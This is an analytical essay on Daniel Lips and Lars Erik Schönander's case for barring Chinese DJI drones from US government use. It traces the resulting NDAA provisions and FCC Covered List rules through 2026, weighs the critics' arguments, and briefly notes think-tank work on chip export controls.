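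## What does he say about Chinese equipment, US networks and export controls?

On August 8, 2023, Lips and his colleague Lars Erik Schönander also argued in The National Interest that public agencies should stop flying Chinese drones, especially those of DJI, which dominates the American market. The House had just passed a bill to reauthorise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. One clause would have stopped the Transportation Secretary from using Chinese or Russian drones to inspect the FAA's infrastructure. The FAA then owned more than a dozen Chinese drones.

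### The argument about DJI

Lips and Schönander describe DJI as "intimately linked to the Chinese government" and say that American agencies use its drones to track highly sensitive information. They fear that this information could end up in Beijing. They also point out that the Army had already stopped using DJI drones in 2017, the Department of Homeland Security had warned about the cybersecurity risks of Chinese drones in 2019, and the Interior Department had grounded its own in 2020.

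They slightly misdescribe one precedent, writing that the 2020 NDAA banned the Defense Department's use of "foreign-made drones". The relevant section has "Foreign-Made" in its heading, but the text covers only drones from a "covered foreign country", according to Wifcon's *Prohibition on Operation or Procurement of Foreign-Made Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. That country was China, as Host (2019) reported when the law passed. The ban also applies to drones from elsewhere that have Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or operating software, but the Pentagon could still buy a French drone with no Chinese parts. The error doesn't weaken their argument, which is about China. Six years later, the government did restrict drones from every foreign country, for partly different reasons.

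Their evidence of DJI's ties to the state is thin. They quote a letter in which sixteen senators from both parties mentioned the company's "identified connections to the Chinese Communist Party" and asked the federal cybersecurity agency for a review. They don't say what the connections are or cite any case in which data from a drone reached the Chinese government.

Chinese law would have given them a better argument. Corrigan (2024) explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that a 2017 law requires every organisation and citizen in China to support state intelligence work. If Beijing can order a company to hand over data, it matters less who owns the company or what its managers want. Wingate (2025) makes this case for the Heritage Foundation in *The Chinese Drone Flying in Your Neighborhood*. But the law applies to all Chinese companies, so it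 gives no reason to single out DJI.

Much of the government's evidence about DJI remains secret. The Pentagon lists it as a "Chinese military company", and DJI has sued to get off the list. In August 2026 a federal appeals court partly reversed a ruling against the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The lower court had not read the classified evidence when it accepted that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Outsiders can't yet check that claim, the government's most serious about the company, because officials blacked out everything but the heading of that section in the public version of the Pentagon's report. The appeals court rejected DJI's other arguments and left it on the list while the lower court looks again.

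### What Lips and Schönander asked for

They called the FAA ban "a reasonable precaution" and urged other federal agencies, states and local governments to give up their Chinese drones too. They also wanted Congress to find out which agencies at every level of government were using such drones. Earlier reviews had shown that many police and public safety agencies had bought DJI drones, "presumably" with Homeland Security grants. A review was worth having because nobody seemed to know how much federal money had gone into these purchases. Lips had described a similar problem in his December 2020 report on states and cities that bought technology federal agencies had banned.

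Some states had already restricted Chinese drones. Florida immediately barred the use of state funds to buy them, while Mississippi and Arkansas chose to phase them out over several years. Lips and Schönander took this as a sign that state leaders saw the threat. Corrigan is more critical of state bans on Chinese technology in general. He told the commission that some were too broad to enforce, and that others named specific companies but didn't stop their technology from coming in through other sellers.

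Finally, Lips and Schönander warned lawmakers about DJI's lobbying. The company and its affiliates had just set up a trade association, the Drone Advocacy Alliance, to oppose restrictions based on a drone's country of origin. Representative Mike Gallagher blamed DJI's lobbying for the failure of an earlier bill. The warning is fair, but DJI's American competitors also have money at stake, and Lips and Schönander say nothing about who would gain from a ban. FLYING's *Defense Policy Bill Would Ban Chinese, Russian Drone Tech in U.S* called the measure Congress eventually adopted "protectionist".

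### What became of the bills

The article discussed two other bills with approval. The American Security Drone Act would stop the federal government from buying drones from certain foreign entities. The Countering CCP Drones Act would go further and put DJI on a blacklist kept by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that use radio.

Congress put a version of the first bill into the 2024 NDAA, which President Biden signed on December 22, 2023, according to Rupprecht Law's *American Security Drone Act of 2023*. It bars federal agencies and federally funded programmes from buying or using drones from countries the government considers security threats. An interim rule from November 2024, available on GovInfo, added the ban to federal purchasing rules. Since December 22, 2025, contractors have also been barred from flying banned drones on federal contracts or spending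 federal money on them, according to *FAR Council Issues Interim Rule*. The purchasing rules on drones expire in December 2028.

This gave Lips most of what he wanted from Washington. The separate FAA clause matters less now that a ban covers the whole federal government, and police departments can no longer count on federal grants to buy DJI drones. A city can still buy them with its own money unless its state forbids it.

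The second bill took longer. The Waterways Journal's *National Defense Bill Contains Chinese Drone Ban* reported that Congress included a version of it in the 2025 NDAA. According to DroneLife's *Congress Passes NDAA FY25*, that version ordered a security review of DJI and Autel, another Chinese manufacturer. The FCC would add them to its blacklist, the Covered List, if the reviewers found an unacceptable risk.

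On December 22, 2025, the FCC listed all foreign-made drones and critical drone components, not just those from DJI and Autel. Officials from national security agencies had concluded that such drones could carry out surveillance, leak data or stop working after a hostile software update. They also wanted the United States to have its own drone industry in case of war. Their full reasoning is in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025).

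Lips and Schönander argued only from the first set of reasons. Drones from allies pose little of the risk they described, so their article can't justify a rule that covers those drones. The industrial argument might still appeal to Lips, who has defended subsidies and trade restrictions for chips on national security grounds.

The listing is also weaker in one way than they expected. They quoted a statement that it would prohibit DJI technology from operating on American communications infrastructure, but it instead stops new models from getting the FCC authorisation required to import or sell them. The FCC (2025) told consumers that they could keep using drones they had bought lawfully.

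In late 2026 the main rules for buyers outside the federal government are these, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, a law firm's summary:

- Companies can't get approval for new foreign models unless an exception applies.
- They can still import and sell models that the FCC approved before the listing, and can send software updates to them until at least January 1, 2029.
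- Drones on a Pentagon list of vetted products, and those that meet a "Buy American" standard, are exempt until January 1, 2028. To meet the standard, a manufacturer must build the drone in the United States, with domestic parts making up more than 65 percent of the cost.
- Other manufacturers can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, and must submit a plan to move production to the United States.

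The last condition has more to do with industrial policy than with data security, since a promise to build a factory in Ohio doesn't show that a drone sold today is safe. In June 2026 the FCC also exempted toy drones, accepting the Pentagon's view that "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" posed no threat (Shepardson, 2026, *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*). To qualify, a toy must weigh less than 150 grams and have no camera, microphone or GPS.

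The FCC may soon also restrict older models. In July 2026 it proposed ending imports and sales of previously approved drones from nine companies, though owners could keep flying theirs, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). It has also proposed withdrawing approval from DJI models with thermal cameras, spraying systems or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light (Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The FCC calls such features "military-grade". Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, still described the rules as proposals on December 1.

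Almost all commenters (98.6 percent) opposed the "military-grade" proposal, and even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would not fully endorse it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. Drone owners are much more likely than others to comment, so the percentage is a poor measure of public opinion. Skydio's reluctance is better evidence that the proposal goes too far, because the company stands to gain from a ban on DJI.

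### What a ban can and cannot protect

David Hursey, a former House staff member, argues in RealClearPolicy's *Congress, Drones, and Unintended Consequences* that banning DJI would do little for security and hurt the people who rely on its drones. He cites estimates that DJI has 70 to 90 percent of the market. Its customers range from roof inspectors to fire departments, and he says most would struggle to find anything as good for the price. He would prefer strict security rules and regular audits.

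Hursey was writing about the Countering CCP Drones Act, so his warnings about small businesses don't apply to a ban on government use. His point about firefighters and police still applies, because Lips and Schönander want local agencies to ground their Chinese drones too. They don't estimate what replacements would cost. Some supporters of a wider ban are more open about the drawbacks. RealClearPolicy's *China’s Attack on U.S. Drone Company Is a Warning* (2024) concedes that the act might well raise prices and reduce choice, but says these drawbacks are worth accepting.

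Hursey's case is weaker on security. He says that TikTok collects much more data than DJI, but that is no reason to let a Chinese company's drone photograph a power station. Audits would help, although an auditor can only check the software that exists on the day of the audit. If Beijing can pressure the manufacturer, a later update could invalidate the auditor's findings.

Corrigan raises a harder problem for Lips. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a flaw in Microsoft Outlook to read email accounts at the State and Commerce departments and dozens of other American organisations. A ban on Chinese equipment would not have stopped them. The FCC's listing of the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in March 2021 also did not protect the phone networks from Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign lasting several years. The hackers got into Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, among others, according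 to *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon* (Simmons, 2025). In February 2026 a senior FBI official said the group was still a broad threat to government and business (CyberScoop, 2026).

These cases show that a ban is not enough, but it still helps. To read email on an American company's system, Chinese hackers have to find a flaw, and the company can fix it once somebody notices. With a Chinese manufacturer, Beijing may be able to demand the data or order a malicious update, and the customer might never find out. A ban closes off that easier route. It also keeps an agency from depending on a Chinese supplier for parts and repairs in a crisis. But it does nothing about weak passwords, unpatched software or data that American companies store carelessly.

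The value of this depends on where the equipment is. Corrigan contrasts a compromised device on a military base with the same device at a primary school in rural Illinois, and says people debating Chinese technology have largely ignored the difference. A poor school district may have to choose between a cheap Chinese security camera and no camera. He recommends targeting bans at the riskiest places and uses, and providing money to replace equipment. A federal programme to help small telecoms companies remove Huawei and ZTE equipment was about $3.1 billion short when he testified.

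Lips and Schönander's best example passes this test, because the FAA's infrastructure is sensitive and a federal agency can afford another drone. Their wider request to states and cities does less well, because it makes no distinction between a drone flown over a brush fire and one flown over an airport. But Corrigan's own figures help explain their impatience. Researchers at CSET found that at least 1,681 state and local bodies bought equipment from five restricted Chinese companies between 2015 and 2021. Most of these purchases were legal, and some of the bodies kept buying after the federal bans began.

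Companies can also evade a ban that names particular manufacturers. Wingate writes that Anzu Robotics used licensed DJI technology to make nearly identical drones in Malaysia and sold them in the United States under its own name. DJI denies any corporate affiliation. The FCC's listing by place of production would cover a new model of this kind. That is the best security argument for including every foreign country, but it also requires honest manufacturers in allied countries to seek exemptions.

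### Hacking and export controls

Lips does not appear to have published anything specifically about Chinese hacking of American networks or data. His older work on federal cybersecurity deals with how agencies detect intruders, whoever sent them. In 2020 he wrote about the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers got in through an American company's software, so he already knew that buying American does not guarantee safety. The drone article would have been stronger if he had said so.

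Lips seems to have taken no specific position on export controls, for chips or anything else, beyond his general defence of trade restrictions in January 2021. Two of his colleagues at the Foundation for American Innovation have been much more active on the subject.

Samuel Hammond, the think tank's AI policy director, submitted testimony to congressional appropriators in May 2024 about the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls (Hammond 2024, *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*). He has since signed a joint letter with officials of two conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action. In the letter, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, Griswold, Hammond and Chartan ask Congress to use the 2027 NDAA to strengthen controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They credit the current controls with "extraordinary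 benefits" but warn that the controls may prove "entirely inadequate" against Chinese efforts to get around them.

In testimony to a House subcommittee on November 20, 2025, senior fellow Dean Ball gave an example of the problem (Ball 2025, in *Export Control Loopholes*). The Dutch company ASML makes almost all advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Some of its older machines can produce both ordinary chips, which China may make freely, and much more advanced ones that fall under American controls. The Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy one such model for ordinary chips. Ball said that once the machines are in China, firms stockpile them or move them to more advanced production lines.
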